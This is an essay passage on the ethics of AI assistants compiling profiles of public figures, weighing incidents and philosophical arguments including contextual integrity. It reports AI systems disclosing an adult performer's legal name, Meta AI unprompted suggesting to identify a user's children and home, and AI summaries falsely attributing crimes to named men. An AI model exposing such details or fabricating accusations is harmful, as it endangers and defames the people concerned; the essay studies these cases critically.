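In February 2026 Grok disclosed the legal name of an adult film performer who had used a stage name since 2012. CyberScoop reports that Grok also revealed her address, but *Incident 1443*, an entry in the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harm involving AI, lists her birth date instead and states that nobody had asked Grok for her name or birth date. The second account of what Grok revealed is more likely to be right because it matches the original reporting by the journalists who discuss the case in 404 Media's podcast episode *Ring Is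 Just Getting Started*.

The performer said that her legal name became public only after Grok disclosed it, and that other AI tools then spread it online. Accounts impersonating her appeared, and stolen videos were reposted under her legal name. It is unclear from these reports whether Grok got the name from an obscure page, a commercial database or a leak. The case is therefore strong evidence that a chatbot can expose the name behind a pseudonym, but weaker evidence about compiling published facts. It also suggests that one disclosure can make later ones easier, since any assistant searching for her can now find the name on many more pages.

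In an older case that involved no language model, a caller falsely told child protection officials that another performer was holding sex parties in front of her children. Officials came to her door unannounced. The caller seemed to know little about her except her legal name. The performer told Jezebel that she suspected the name came from Wikipedia, but she could not be sure.

Commercial data can expose someone's private life even when it contains no names. In 2021 The Pillar, a Catholic news site, obtained location records from phone apps and looked for a phone that regularly appeared where a senior church official lived and worked. The official resigned because of impending media reports, shortly before the site published what the phone's other movements and apps suggested about his sex life. Journalists compiled these details from records that were for sale but that the official had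 never published. The Pillar argued that the story mattered because he held high office in a church that expects its priests to be celibate.

In early 2024, social media users speculated about why the Princess of Wales had stopped appearing in public after abdominal surgery. They compared photographs, palace statements and the dates of her absences, and came up with theories about a divorce, a coma and a body double. On 22 March she announced that she had cancer and was having chemotherapy, and explained that she and her husband had needed time to tell their children.

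The amateur investigators correctly suspected that something was wrong, but they were mistaken about almost everything else. Their clues resembled the absences and the photograph in Lind's health profile, and were just as little help in telling one explanation from another. Nobody can know whether the princess would have waited longer if strangers had left her alone.

### Children and other relatives

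The attacker went to Salas's house because of the office she held, but he killed her son. Relatives can also lose their privacy indirectly, often because other relatives have posted about them.

In September 2026 Kalie Robins posted a video of herself and one of her young daughters singing in the car. On Facebook, the built-in assistant Meta AI displayed a suggested question beneath the video: "Who's the child passenger?" When Robins clicked it, the assistant named both of her daughters. Harrison Dupré (2026) reported in *Mother Horrified When Meta's AI Scours Instagram and Facebook for Invasive Information* that the assistant had apparently combined her page with years of posts by other people, including a grandmother's photograph of a newborn. Robins said her own posts on the account did not give the girls' names.

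Meta AI then suggested asking where Robins lived. She said it worked out an answer by connecting old posts about her previous homes with newer posts. She also said it produced a photograph she had deleted years before, though she didn't know how.

Robins wasn't well known when this happened. Her later video about the incident spread widely, with more than 5.6 million views according to Tech Times UK's *'Are You F\*\*\*ing Kidding Me?'* (2026). Her case is still relevant to public figures because of where the information came from. A minister who keeps her children off her own page can't easily stop their grandmother from posting about a birthday.

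Meta said that the feature was meant to help people learn more about posts and used only information the user could already see. It acknowledged that Robins should not have received the prompts and said it had fixed the problem. If Meta's description is accurate, a stranger might have received a much less detailed answer, because Robins could presumably see family posts that strangers could not. That makes the incident less alarming as a leak, but Meta's description doesn't explain why the system suggested investigating a child when nobody had asked it to.

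### The wrong man's record

Ashley MacIsaac, a Canadian fiddler, was due to play for the Sipekne'katik First Nation in Nova Scotia in December 2025, but the organisers cancelled. They had apparently read in Google's AI Overview, the summary above its search results, that he had been convicted of sexual assault and of luring someone over the internet. He has no such convictions. According to the account he gave in Gizmodo's *Prominent Canadian Musician Says Gig Was Cancelled*, the summary had merged his biography with that of another man named MacIsaac from eastern Canada.

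The software had made the same kind of mistake as an agent that attributes the physiotherapist's bankruptcy to Lind, and this time the organisers acted on it. They later told MacIsaac that they deeply regretted the harm to his reputation, livelihood and sense of safety, and invited him to perform in future. Google changed the results and said that it uses such mistakes to improve its systems. MacIsaac could not find out how many other promoters had read the summary and hired someone else without telling him.

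He has since sued Google for $1.5 million. According to the Irish Examiner's *Canadian fiddler sues Google*, he claims the company is liable for the "foreseeable republication" of its summary, meaning that Google should have expected people to repeat it.

Robby Starbuck, a conservative American activist, sued Meta in April 2025, saying that its AI assistant had falsely placed him at the January 2021 attack on the US Capitol. A Meta executive apologised, and the company told The Hill (*Meta executive apologizes after conservative activist Robby Starbuck sues*) that it had already released updates to its models. The two sides settled that August, and Starbuck became an adviser to Meta on political bias in its AI. It isn't clear whether the assistant had confused him with someone else or made the claim up, so MacIsaac's case is the better example of compilation going wrong.

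### Threats, and people who leave public life

Threats to officials are common, at least in the United States. In 2024 the Brennan Center for Justice, a policy institute, published surveys of more than 1,700 officeholders. Among state legislators, 43 per cent reported threats or attacks within the previous three years, and 18 per cent of local officeholders reported them within the previous year and a half. With insults and harassment included, the figures were 89 and 52 per cent.

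Police have also recorded more threats against public officials. The US Marshals Service, which protects federal judges, counted 224 serious threats against them in the 2021 fiscal year and 457 in 2023. The Capitol Police, who protect Congress, assessed 9,474 worrying statements and threats in 2024 and nearly 15,000 in 2025. Better reporting may explain some of the increase, but probably not all of it.

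None of these figures measures how often a threat depended on a compiled profile. Anyone can send an abusive email to a legislator's office using the address it publishes. Sending a letter to her home or naming her child's school in a message requires more information, but the published totals don't count such threats separately. They therefore don't show that people-search sites or language models caused the rise.

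The surveys are more useful as evidence that fear changes what officials do. About four in ten local officeholders told the Brennan Center that abuse had made them less willing to run for re-election or higher office. When an official quietly decides not to run again, journalists have no incident to report, so this kind of harm is probably more common than the documented cases suggest. Robins made a similar but smaller change when she decided to take down identifiable pictures of her children and asked relatives and friends to do the same.

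### Jets, a house and a bribed congressman

Powerful people sometimes describe unwelcome scrutiny as a danger, and the danger can be hard to assess. Jack Sweeney, a student in Florida, ran social media accounts that followed the private jets of celebrities and billionaires. Aircraft broadcast their positions by radio, and hobbyists around the world pick up the broadcasts. Sweeney's software matched the signals to particular owners' planes without needing a language model.

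In December 2022, soon after he bought Twitter, Musk suspended the account that tracked his jet, saying that a stalker had followed a car carrying his young son. The *Washington Post* reported that police saw no link between the incident and the account. The confrontation took place about a day after the account last located the jet, and some 26 miles from the airport. Taylor Swift's lawyers later threatened Sweeney with legal action, citing her stalkers. Her fear was reasonable, since she has had several stalkers and an arrival time could help someone wait outside an airport. But journalists also used the flight data to estimate the flights' carbon dioxide emissions, and no known attack on Musk or Swift depended on the data.

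The benefit was much clearer in the case of Randy "Duke" Cunningham, a Republican congressman from California who sat on the committee that funds the US military. In 2005 Marcus Stern, a reporter at Copley News Service, was curious about Cunningham's foreign travel and also looked at his property records. They showed that Cunningham had sold his house in November 2003 for $1,675,000. The buyer was a company named after the street address of a defence contractor's Washington office. The contractor was MZM.

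Stern then found that the new owner had put the house back on the market almost immediately and eventually sold it for $975,000, a loss of $700,000 during a property boom. Meanwhile, MZM was winning tens of millions of dollars in military work. Each record alone could have had an innocent explanation, since people misjudge house prices and contractors win contracts, but together they suggested that a businessman had overpaid a congressman who could help him.

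Stern published the story in June 2005, and federal investigators took it up. The property records had raised the suspicion, but proving the crime required the investigators' legal powers. By the end of November, Cunningham had resigned and pleaded guilty to taking at least $2.4 million in bribes, which also included a yacht and antique furniture. A judge sentenced him to more than eight years in prison.

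No language model was involved, but an agent would be well suited to these steps. It could compare the property records of every member of a legislature with company registers and lists of contracts. An assistant that refused to look at any record of a politician's home would have missed Cunningham's bribe. But an assistant could have revealed the bribe with only the buyer, the dates and the two prices, without saying where the house was.

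## Does earlier publication make a detail fair to compile?

Marcus Stern used public property records to expose a bribed congressman, and a stranger could use equally public sources to work out when Lind's house is empty. People usually defend compiling by saying that nobody can complain when someone puts together facts that were already out. If earlier publication is enough, working out when Lind is away is as fair as exposing the bribery.

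### The case for yes

The philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson gave this defence an influential form in 1975. She imagined someone who leaves a picture where a visitor would find it hard to miss. She concluded that the owner has waived his right to keep the picture private, even if he left it there by accident, so a visitor who looks does him no wrong. Rumbold and Wilson (2018), in *Privacy Rights and Public Information*, treat this conclusion as the standard statement of the view. Thomson also thought that nobody violates a man's privacy simply by knowing something about him. A reader who has honestly learned three facts about Lind may therefore think about all three at once.

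Mainz (2022) argues in *Inferences and the Right to Privacy* that anyone who obtains information legitimately can draw any inference from it without violating a right to privacy. In his example, Smith tells Tom, a doctor, that he is on dialysis. Smith doesn't realise that this reveals a kidney problem, which he doesn't want Tom to know about, but Tom infers it. Tom got one premise from Smith and the other from a textbook, and the conclusion follows by elementary logic, so it is hard to identify a point at which he wronged anyone. Mainz compares this with Robert Nozick's theory of property, in which a distribution is just if it arose from a just one by just steps.

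Stopping people from using what they have seen would also limit their freedom. The philosopher Nissenbaum (1998) opposes this argument in *Protecting Privacy in an Information Age*, but illustrates it with a woman who walks through town in a red sweater. She can't expect passers-by to look away, forget the sweater or keep quiet about it. Nissenbaum calls this the "knock-down" argument, because so many philosophers, judges and businesses have treated it as decisive. In one American case, tax agents pieced together documents that a man had shredded into strips four millimetres wide. The court saw no violation of his privacy, since he had thrown the strips away where anyone might have rummaged for them.

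Volokh (2000) argues in *Freedom of Speech and Information Privacy* that a right to control information about oneself is in practice a right to have the government stop other people from talking, and that it requires somebody to decide which facts others have good reason to know. He discusses Diaz, the first woman to be student president of her community college, who sued the *Oakland Tribune* for reporting that she was transgender. An appeals court let the case go ahead because it saw little connection between that fact and her fitness for office. Volokh saw no connection either, but some voters would have, and he argues that judges and jurors should not choose the criteria by which people vote. *Autonomy and informational privacy, or gossip* goes further, arguing that free speech should prevail whenever it conflicts with a right to sue over the spreading of private information.

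Volokh objects to government coercion. He accepts that courts can enforce promises of confidentiality, and he says market pressure and social norms help protect privacy without restricting speech. His argument therefore doesn't oblige an AI company to let its assistant compile whatever a user asks for. But his question about relevance is still awkward for the company, because its opinion of what voters need to know would affect what a great many of them could easily find out.

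Limits on publishing can also shield people who hold power. *Free Speech and Doxing*, by Volokh and Bambauer, discusses the New Jersey law named after Daniel Anderl, which lets judges and police officers, but not private citizens, demand that others not publish their home addresses. Charles Kratovil, a local journalist, had found that a police chief lived a long way from the town he served, and wanted to print the address as proof. The state's supreme court upheld the law, so Kratovil could still report that the chief lived far away, but could not give readers the address to check.

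Richard Posner, an American judge who applied economics to law, doubted that most secrecy deserved protection. In *The Right of Privacy*, Posner (1978) attempted an economic analysis of privacy, and in a shorter version he argued that valuing organisations' privacy above individuals' would make more economic sense. He later distinguished two reasons for concealment in *Privacy, Surveillance, and Law*. People dislike strangers seeing them naked even when it has no consequences, but they hide other facts because they fear someone will use the information. In a passage that Econlib (2005) quotes, he says that people who hide discreditable facts to get a job, a spouse or an inheritance are committing "a species of fraud".

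The comparison with fraud suits politicians, who ask for power based on an account of themselves that they largely write. But it applies only where concealment misleads somebody. A voter who doesn't know about the building contract may have a false picture of Lind, but hiding when she goes to the gym misleads no voter. Health is a harder case. Posner didn't want the law to help people hide their medical history from insurers, and voters might claim a similar interest in a legislator's illness. Even if hiding an illness were a kind of fraud, an assistant could not expose it by guessing.

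### Who published it, and for whom?

Lind published none of the eight facts. A gym, a school, a charity and a photographer published four of them, and the parliament and official registers published the other four. She chose to do some of the things they record, such as voting and giving money, but her husband could not have become a director without appearing in the company register. The actress Rebecca Schaeffer similarly had to give the state her address to drive. Her murderer traced her through drivers' records, and Nissenbaum recalls that people were indignant about the records as well as the killing.

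Lind chose public life and knew what came with it, as defenders of compiling can point out, but her child made no such choice. Devine argues in *The Political Privacy Dilemma* that citizens also have an interest in their leaders' privacy, so Lind's choice may not settle the matter even in her own case.

People who willingly reveal something usually have a particular audience in mind. Supermarket customers accept that other shoppers can see into their trolleys, but Nissenbaum argues that they have not agreed to let a company record the contents, sell the record and use it to predict their behaviour. Under the knock-down argument, consent to being seen counts as consent to everything that follows. She suggests patents and copyright as a model for separating the two, because they let inventors and authors show their work without giving up control of it. The comparison is weak because, as Volokh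 points out, intellectual property law generally doesn't let anyone stop others from stating facts. But a shopper's consent can still be limited even if she doesn't own the facts about her shopping.

People have objected when organisations ignored that limit. In 1990 the software company Lotus and the credit bureau Equifax announced a disc of household data on about 120 million Americans, including their estimated incomes and buying habits. The companies cancelled it after some 30,000 letters of protest, though they insisted they had used only public information. In 2014 the British charity Samaritans launched Radar, an app that scanned public tweets for signs of suicidal feelings and alerted any of the writer's followers who had signed up for it. Samaritans also said privacy was not an issue because the tweets were public, and withdrew the app after nine days. Such objections are good evidence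 that many people had not agreed to a practice, though they don't prove it was wrong.

The word "public" causes similar confusion. In 2016, Danish researchers released data on nearly 70,000 users of the dating site OkCupid, including answers about drugs and sexual preferences, and one researcher dismissed complaints by saying that the data were already public. Hartzog (2019) argues in *The Public Information Fallacy* that nobody knows what the word means. People use it for information that anyone could reach, that is widely known, that isn't private, or that the state has designated as public. All eight of Lind's facts are public if the word means that anyone could reach them, but only four are if it means that an official body released them, and perhaps none are if it means that they are widely known.

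Hartzog concludes that calling something public is a value judgement, and that people should argue about the values directly. Volokh makes much the same complaint about "newsworthy" and "of public concern", which he considers too vague to justify restrictions on speech. Each criticises terms the other side relies on, and both criticisms seem right.

Rumbold and Wilson reject Thomson's claim that people can waive a right by accident, because a driver who absent-mindedly leaves the keys in her car still owns it. They imagine Annabel, a famous actress who posts her DNA sequence online to encourage donations to research, unaware that it reveals a rare genetic disorder. Brian, a researcher, discovers the disorder from the sequence and tells the newspapers. Annabel meant to publish the sequence but not the diagnosis, so in their view Brian violates her right to privacy.

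They accept that, on this view, Sherlock Holmes would infringe Annabel's right just by trying to deduce her condition from her conversation at a party, if he knew that she wanted to keep it private. Mainz objects that this asks too much. Suppose Tim knows that his neighbour wants to keep his politics private, and that he would guess them if he learned the model of the neighbour's truck. Tim would then have some duty to avoid learning the model, even if the neighbour loves talking about the truck. Mainz adds that, on some accounts of consent, people can waive a right through what they communicate, whatever they intended.

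Mainz is more convincing about private thoughts, but an assistant gives its conclusions to someone else. Most people would blame Brian for going to the newspapers. An assistant that tells a user about Lind's supposed illness is acting more like Brian than Holmes, and its disclosure is harder to excuse because Brian's diagnosis was at least correct.

But intention is a poor guide when the subject has power. A bribed congressman doesn't intend anyone to connect his house with a defence contractor, and Rumbold and Wilson's account seems to give him a claim against a reporter who does. They can reply that other considerations sometimes override a right, as when a detective looks into a suspect's private life. That gives the right answer, but only because the public's interest in the bribe outweighs what the congressman intended.

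### If each part is permissible, is the whole?

Suppose it was acceptable to publish each of Lind's eight facts. To conclude that an assistant may hand over any combination of them, one has to assume that combining them changes nothing important. Let *v* be the good that comes from telling someone a fact, minus the harm. For two facts *a* and *b*,

*v*(*a* and *b*) = *v*(*a*) + *v*(*b*) + *i*(*a*, *b*)

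where *i* is whatever changes because the person has both. If *i* is zero or positive, two acceptable facts make an acceptable pair. If it is negative enough, they don't. On an invented scale, the gym's post might be worth 1 and the property record 2. If together they tell a burglar when the house is empty, *i* might be −20, and the pair is worth −17.

Reading the gym's post is legitimate, and so is reading the property record. The dispute is over whether it is also legitimate to give both to a stranger. Mainz could object that rights don't work like sums, and that a series of legitimate steps can't end in a wrong. But giving both details to the stranger is one of those steps, so the objection is circular.

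Combining facts is most obviously harmful when together they support a damaging conclusion that nobody published, as with Lind's health. It can also do harm without any inference, by removing the facts' practical obscurity. Sometimes it changes how a fact can be used. The school newsletter thanked a parent in front of other parents, but a stranger could use the same sentence in a profile to find her child.

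Volokh and Bambauer describe a real change of use during California's campaign over a ban on same-sex marriage, when people combined lists of donors who supported the ban with public address records to map where the donors lived. Donor lists let voters see who is paying for a campaign. The maps also gave neighbours a way to put social pressure on the donors, and could have helped someone vandalise their homes. Bambauer observes that people tend to call such exposure doxing or accountability depending on whether they mind the pressure. Anyone who estimates *i* for a politician they dislike is open to the same bias, which is a good reason to identify a specific harm before withholding a combination.

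*i* is often close to zero. Compiling Lind's party, constituency, committee seats and speeches produces a longer account of her career and reveals nothing else. The same is true of a singer's albums or a judge's published rulings. In these cases the argument from permissible parts works, and an assistant would achieve nothing by asking users why they wanted to know. Most questions about public figures are probably of this kind.

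Lind's three profiles are different because combining the details matters in each. For her movements, *i* is strongly negative. It is also negative for her health, whether the guess is right or wrong, because she would have good reason to keep a real illness private. For the building contract, *i* is positive, so a rule against combining published facts would suppress the most useful profile along with the dangerous one.

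### "Anyone could have found it"

Refusing to compile published details can protect someone even when a user could find them without an assistant, because most people give up the search early or never start. Some people argue that such a refusal protects nobody, but their argument assumes that everyone who could find a fact does find it.

Nissenbaum illustrates the gap with a murder suspect in a detective novel. Hundreds of people saw him jogging in Central Park at the time of the crime, but he has no alibi because nobody noticed him. Public records were similarly obscure when people had to visit a courthouse or licensing office to read them, and officials opened many of them to the public when that was still the only way to read them. *Privacy, Publicity, and the Right to Be Forgotten* (Carnegy-Arbuthnott, 2023) examines rules that leave old information in its archive but stop search engines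 from making it easier to find.

An assistant's effect depends on how much work it removes. Suppose that 1,000 people are curious about where Lind lives, but only 20 would persist until they had traced the family trust to the property record. If an assistant answers all 1,000, it gives the address to 980 people who would not have found it. Suppose that four of the 1,000 wish her harm. They are more determined than the rest, so three of them might already be among the 20. Fifty times as many people then learn the address, but only one of the additional 980 wishes her harm. The danger therefore grows by much less than a factor of fifty, but satisfying the idle curiosity of the other 979 still does not justify it.

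The same arithmetic applies to the building contract, except that the 980 extra people are now voters who learn something useful. The effort of looking kept out anyone without patience or money, whatever their reasons. It protected Lind's house from casual intruders and also shielded her vote from casual scrutiny, but a stalker with a free month could get past it. Removing that effort increases both the harm done by harmful profiles and the value of useful ones.

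For the same reason, the argument that details are "findable anyway" can't excuse harmful answers without implying that useful ones are pointless too. If an agent saves a journalist days of work, it also removes work that would have hindered a stalker. The argument is strongest when the details take almost no work to find. For example, telling a user how Lind voted saves them one search of the parliamentary website, so refusing would protect nothing.

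Volokh allowed in 2000 that information technology might someday become powerful enough for speech about people to threaten their dignity and freedom, but he thought this remote possibility was no reason to restrict speech at the time. Cheap agents have made the threat less remote, although a dossier on one person is still far from destroying anyone's freedom. They have done more to weaken the assumption that a fact, once published, can't become any more exposed.

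### How much weight publication carries

Publication gives an assistant a reason to use a fact. If a fact comes from a lawful and open source, repeating it betrays no confidence, and the user can usually check it. Neither is true of an address from a stolen customer list, even if someone has posted the list online. Publication also means the subject has already lost whatever control she had over the fact, so her embarrassment alone doesn't justify withholding it.

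Earlier publication most strongly supports compiling Lind's votes and her husband's directorship, because official bodies publish such records so that people can see what legislators and companies do. The support is weaker for the property record, which is meant to show who owns the house, not to help anyone work out when it is empty. It is weaker still for the school newsletter, whose readers were other parents. There is no such support for including the claim that Lind has Parkinson's disease, because nobody has published it.

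## How does contextual integrity judge a compiled profile?

Lind's school wrote its newsletter for other parents, and that seems to matter when an assistant repeats its contents to a stranger, even though anyone could have read them. Helen Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity offers an explanation. She argues that people have privacy when information about them moves according to the norms of the setting it came from, rather than when they keep it secret or control it.

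Nissenbaum (2004) developed the theory in *Privacy as Contextual Integrity* to address surveillance in public, such as closed-circuit television and the loyalty cards that let shops record purchases. She drew on the political philosopher Michael Walzer, who argued that each sphere of life should distribute its goods by its own standards, so that money may buy a car but not a court's verdict. She applied this idea to information, arguing that giving an employer a fact that a patient told a doctor can be unjust, even if nobody lied or stole to get it.

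### Contexts, norms and flows

In this theory, a context is an area of social life such as health care, education or politics. It has roles, activities, norms of behaviour, and purposes such as curing the sick. A context isn't tied to a place, so a teacher who discusses a pupil's marks with her mother in a supermarket is still acting within education and subject to its norms.

The 2004 article divided the norms that concern information into norms of appropriateness and norms of distribution. Norms of appropriateness determine which facts suit a context. *Privacy as Contextual Integrity (Part 2)* (Zimmer, 2005) gives the example of a medical setting, where people share details of their physical condition but not their salary. Norms of distribution determine where a fact may go next, so a doctor may discuss a patient's condition with a specialist but not with the patient's boss.

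By 2010 Nissenbaum was using a single kind of norm that describes a whole information flow, meaning one movement of information from one party to another. She set this out in her book *Privacy in Context*, which Internet2, a networking consortium of American universities, has excerpted at length. Describing a flow takes five parameters:

flow = (subject, sender, recipient, type of information, transmission principle)

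The transmission principle is the condition under which information passes. For example, one person may tell another in confidence, the law may require disclosure, somebody may pay for the information, or both sides may share equally.

Nissenbaum (2019), in *Contextual Integrity Up and Down the Data Food Chain*, argues that street cameras remove reciprocity, because people can see a passer-by but not whoever is watching the screen. She is replying to defenders of the cameras, who point out that any passer-by could have seen the same people. She also insists on describing people by their roles, because knowing that the recipient is the subject's doctor helps us find the right norm, while knowing only that she is "person A" doesn't.

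### One newsletter, two flows

When the school thanked Lind, the flow was roughly this:

(Lind as a parent, the school, other parents, her help at the school, for the school community)

When an assistant puts the same sentence in a profile, the flow becomes:

(Lind as a legislator, the assistant, any user who asks, where her child goes to school, on request and without her knowledge)

All five entries have changed, even if the assistant copied the sentence word for word. The change in the type of information is easy to miss. The other parents already knew which school they were reading about, so they learned only that Lind had helped, but a stranger also learns the name of the school.

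By comparison, the parliament publishes Lind's vote on the building contract to everyone because it has a duty to, and the vote concerns her as a legislator. An assistant that repeats the vote is a new sender, and it is answering a request instead of fulfilling a duty, but the subject's role, the audience and the information stay the same. Nissenbaum sees in this kind of flow no loss of privacy to weigh against the benefit, because constituents expect to know how their representatives vote.

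### Testing the three profiles

To apply the test, someone first describes the new flow of information, identifies its context and compares the flow with the norms already settled there. A flow that departs from those norms is a prima facie violation, meaning it is considered wrong unless someone can defend it. Nissenbaum gives existing norms this advantage because she presumes they represent a compromise among many interests.

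The next step is to evaluate whether the new flow is better than the old norm. The evaluation considers who gains and who loses, then wider values such as fairness and democracy, and finally the purposes of the context, which is the theory's most distinctive part. Weighing a patient's interest in keeping her records from employers against their interest in reading them may never settle the question. Nissenbaum points out that patients who fear exposure may lie to their doctors or stay away, which defeats the purpose of medicine. The same reasoning can also allow a doctor to report a patient's contagious disease to public health officials without her agreement, because reporting helps stop the disease from spreading.

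The table applies the test to the three profiles of Lind.

| Profile | Recipient | Type of information | Transmission principle | Verdict and reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Movements | From the gym's followers, other parents and people checking ownership to anyone who asks | From a class, a thank-you and a property title to where she lives and when she is out | From sharing within a community, or inspecting a register, to delivery on request | Reject: it endangers Lind and her child and serves no purpose of the gym, the school, the register or politics |
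| Health | From the charity's supporters, readers of the parliamentary record and viewers of one photograph to anyone who asks | From a gift, some absences and a location to a supposed diagnosis | From open publication of each clue to disclosure of a medical claim without her consent | Reject: it is probably false, and it penalises her for giving to charity |
| Building contract | Hardly changes, since any citizen could read both records | From a directorship and a vote to a possible conflict of interest | From two official publications to delivery on request | Accept: it helps voters judge how she used her office |

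No source published a routine, a diagnosis or a conflict of interest, so a strict comparison counts against all three profiles because each contains a new type of information. A defender of the contract profile could answer that reporters have compared registers with votes for generations, so the profile follows a settled norm of political journalism. But the profiles differ mainly in how they fare in the evaluation.

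The evaluation of the profile of Lind's movements includes its effect on schools as well as the danger to her. Schools rely on parents to help, and a mother may stop helping if she expects strangers to read about it. The health profile could similarly hurt the charity, since people may prefer not to donate if they learn that a donation suggests they are ill. Voters have an interest in whether a legislator can do her job, but a guess about her health that is probably wrong does little to help them judge that.

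Lind may dislike the contract profile just as much. Her dislike is one interest among several, and it counts for less because the purpose of the context is to let voters hold her to account. But the verdict depends on how the assistant words the profile. If it says that Lind took a bribe, it makes a claim that neither record supports.

The theory also allows partial disclosure. If a constituent asks whether Lind's family owns property in the district, an assistant could confirm that it does without giving the address. That changes the type of information shared and removes most of the danger.

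### Inferences and the data food chain

The table treats each profile as one flow, although each combines several earlier flows. This causes little trouble for plain aggregation, which shows up as a change of recipient. Nobody at the gym knew about the family trust, but an assistant's user learns about the gym class and the trust together.

An inference is harder to judge because there is no earlier flow of information to compare it with. Lind's supposed diagnosis had not passed from a doctor to a patient, or between anyone else, before the assistant wrote it down.

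Nissenbaum's 2019 article addresses this problem with the metaphor of a food chain, in which analysts feed on simple data to produce richer data. She borrows an example from the legal scholar Ruth Gavison, in which a priest at a party mentions that the first person who confessed to him had committed a murder. Later a guest greets the priest and says he was the priest's first penitent. Anyone who heard both remarks now knows that the guest committed a murder, though neither remark alone revealed this.

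Companies that infer things about their customers usually assume that the rules for the data also cover what they infer from it. On this view, a shop that may record purchases of vitamins and toiletries may also use them to work out that a customer is pregnant, as the American chain Target did. Many people feel the reverse, that the strict norms about pregnancy should also cover the shopping list.

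Nissenbaum accepts neither as a general rule. She argues that how someone reached a conclusion doesn't determine where it may be shared. She draws a comparison with fertiliser bombs, which nobody would defend on the ground that each ingredient is legal and useful. Likewise, the doctor in Mainz's example may be entitled to infer Smith's kidney problem without being entitled to tell Smith's employer.

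Sometimes the best remedy is to restrict the ingredients, and American officials proposed a register of people who buy large amounts of ammonium nitrate. In Lind's case this would be clumsy, because restricting the gym's post would keep it from voters as well as burglars. The gym also can't foresee what others will combine with its post. An assistant can see the whole combination before it answers, so it is better to apply the restriction there.

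Nissenbaum would require whoever makes an inference to show that it causes no harm, including to the people about whom it is wrong. An assistant that named everyone with Lind's three clues as a patient would be wrong about most of them, so it could hardly meet that requirement.

Truth isn't one of the five parameters, so a correct diagnosis and an invented one can have the same subject, sender, recipient, type and transmission principle. The difference appears only in the evaluation, as a harm to Lind and to anyone who believes the profile. This leaves a gap in the description when the software makes things up.

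Nissenbaum once believed that examining flows one by one could protect privacy well enough, but she now thinks the scale of data analysis has overwhelmed that approach. When a flow has no useful precedent, she suggests describing it and going straight to the evaluation. This is possible for a profile of one legislator, though it would be exhausting to repeat for every link among eighty facts.

### What the formal version can express

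A computer could take over some of that labour if the norms were precise enough. Barth, Datta and colleagues (2006), in *Privacy and Contextual Integrity*, translated part of the theory into logic, with Nissenbaum as one of the authors. Kafura (2009), in *Contextual Integrity*, a set of lecture slides, summarises the machinery. Let *P* be the set of people and organisations and *T* the set of attributes, such as an address. A knowledge state *k* is a set of triples (*p*, *q*, *t*), each meaning that *p* knows attribute *t* of *q*. A message *m* contains pairs of a person and an attribute. If *r* receives the message, the new state is

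*k*′ = *k* ∪ ({*r*} × content(*m*))

In words, *r* now knows everything in the message as well as whatever he knew before. Norms then determine which messages people may send. A positive norm allows a flow, and a negative norm forbids one that fails to meet some condition. The conditions can refer to past and future events because the model uses temporal logic, which has operators for ideas like "previously" and "eventually". For example, it can easily express an American health rule that lets a hospital show patients their psychotherapy notes only after the psychiatrist has approved. Barth and colleagues found that the model could capture many notions of privacy in American laws on health, finance and children, and that standard procedures can check compliance.

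The model also has rules for computing one attribute from others, such as age from birth date. In principle, a rule could combine Lind's address with the hour of her class to work out when she is away from home, and a norm could forbid an assistant to send the hour to anyone who already has the address. But somebody would have to think of this combination beforehand, and a long profile contains far too many combinations to list.

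The model handles her health badly because its computation rules deal in certainties and cannot represent that three clues make a disease 23 per cent likely. A rule that the clues reveal Parkinson's disease would be false. Without that rule, the model treats a message containing all three clues as a donation, some absences and a photograph, each of which may be allowed, but a reader will still infer from them that she may have Parkinson's.

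The logic can check a flow against supplied norms, but it can't evaluate whether those norms are good. Later research has tried to derive norms from the purpose of a context. According to CPS-VO's *Contextual Integrity for Computer Systems* (2023), a report on that project, the researchers made progress but still needed to understand how contexts form and what determines their purposes. SoS-VO's *Spotlight on Lablet Research #6* describes a layer they added to the model because people may disagree about the state of a system. For example, two users could agree on a norm about "conflicts of interest" but disagree about whether Lind has one.

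### Who chooses the context?

A compiled profile has no obvious context. The law professor Mihailis Diamantis writes in *The Danger of Contextual Integrity* that scholars compared search engines with public libraries when assessing them. An assistant writing about Lind resembles a librarian, but it also resembles a newspaper, a private detective and a gossiping neighbour, and their norms differ. Lind's lawyer could even place her husband's directorship in the context of marriage, where norms of confidentiality are strong, and ask that the assistant leave it out.

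Diamantis thinks this freedom would favour whoever can pay for the best arguments. If courts adopted the theory, he predicts, companies that depend on data would gradually persuade honest judges to reduce privacy protection, because they are in court more often and have more money. He quotes the sociologist James Rule, who doubted that conscientious analysts would reach the same conclusions from the same facts. Yet of the recent law articles Diamantis found that did more than mention the theory, 85 per cent adopted it without criticism.

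His prediction is about courtrooms, but the same worry applies more strongly to an assistant, because the company that runs it chooses the context, applies the norms and approves the result. Lind isn't there to argue for a different context.

Nissenbaum's procedure limits the choice of context. It calls for one at a familiar level of generality, such as health care, so a company can't invent a context called "profile services" for supplying profiles. Trying several plausible contexts also shows whether the verdict depends on the choice. A librarian, an editor and a decent neighbour would all hesitate to tell a stranger when Lind's house is empty. A private detective might, though a careful one would want to know who the client was. The librarian would fetch both records about the contract, and the editor would print the story. Only the context of marriage would favour withholding those records,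 and it fits poorly because Lind cast her vote as a legislator.

The choice of context does matter for the missed Tuesday vote. Her presence at the gym is evidence about how she does her job if it counts as part of politics, but nobody's business if it counts as part of her leisure. People who disagree about this will probably choose the context that suits them, and the theory gives them little help in settling the disagreement.

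### Old norms and local norms

Presuming in favour of settled norms can protect the wrong people. Nissenbaum anticipates that critics will call the idea of a fair compromise naive, because practices often become settled when they suit the powerful. She hopes that the evaluation will expose such cases. The worry is particularly strong with politicians, since they help to write the rules on what the public may see. Suppose a parliament has always kept its members' business interests in a ledger that visitors may read but not copy. A citizen who wanted to compare the ledger with the members' votes would have to justify breaking a settled norm. For records of how officials use their power, it seems better to drop the presumption and go straight to the evaluation.

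Norms can also change too easily. If assistants compile everyone's movements for ten years, people will come to expect it, and the comparison will no longer show anything unusual. Nissenbaum complains that practices which once flouted expectations have already become normal. Only the evaluation could then count against such practices, and it would start without a presumption against them.

Nora McDonald and Andrea Forte, two of the critics Diamantis cites, argue that an analysis based on norms can miss the particular concerns of vulnerable people. Most people give out their legal names without a thought, but judging by that norm would miss the danger to the adult performer whose name Grok disclosed.

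Norms also differ between countries. Norway lets residents look up one another's income and tax, while American tax returns are confidential. Since 2014 Norwegians have also been able to see who looked them up, which changed the transmission principle but not the information. Nissenbaum allows for such differences and admits that most of her examples come from the contemporary United States. Shvartzshnaider, Sanfilippo and Apthorpe observe in *Contextual Integrity as a Gauge for Governing Knowledge Commons* that communities within one country also respond to the same flows in very different ways.

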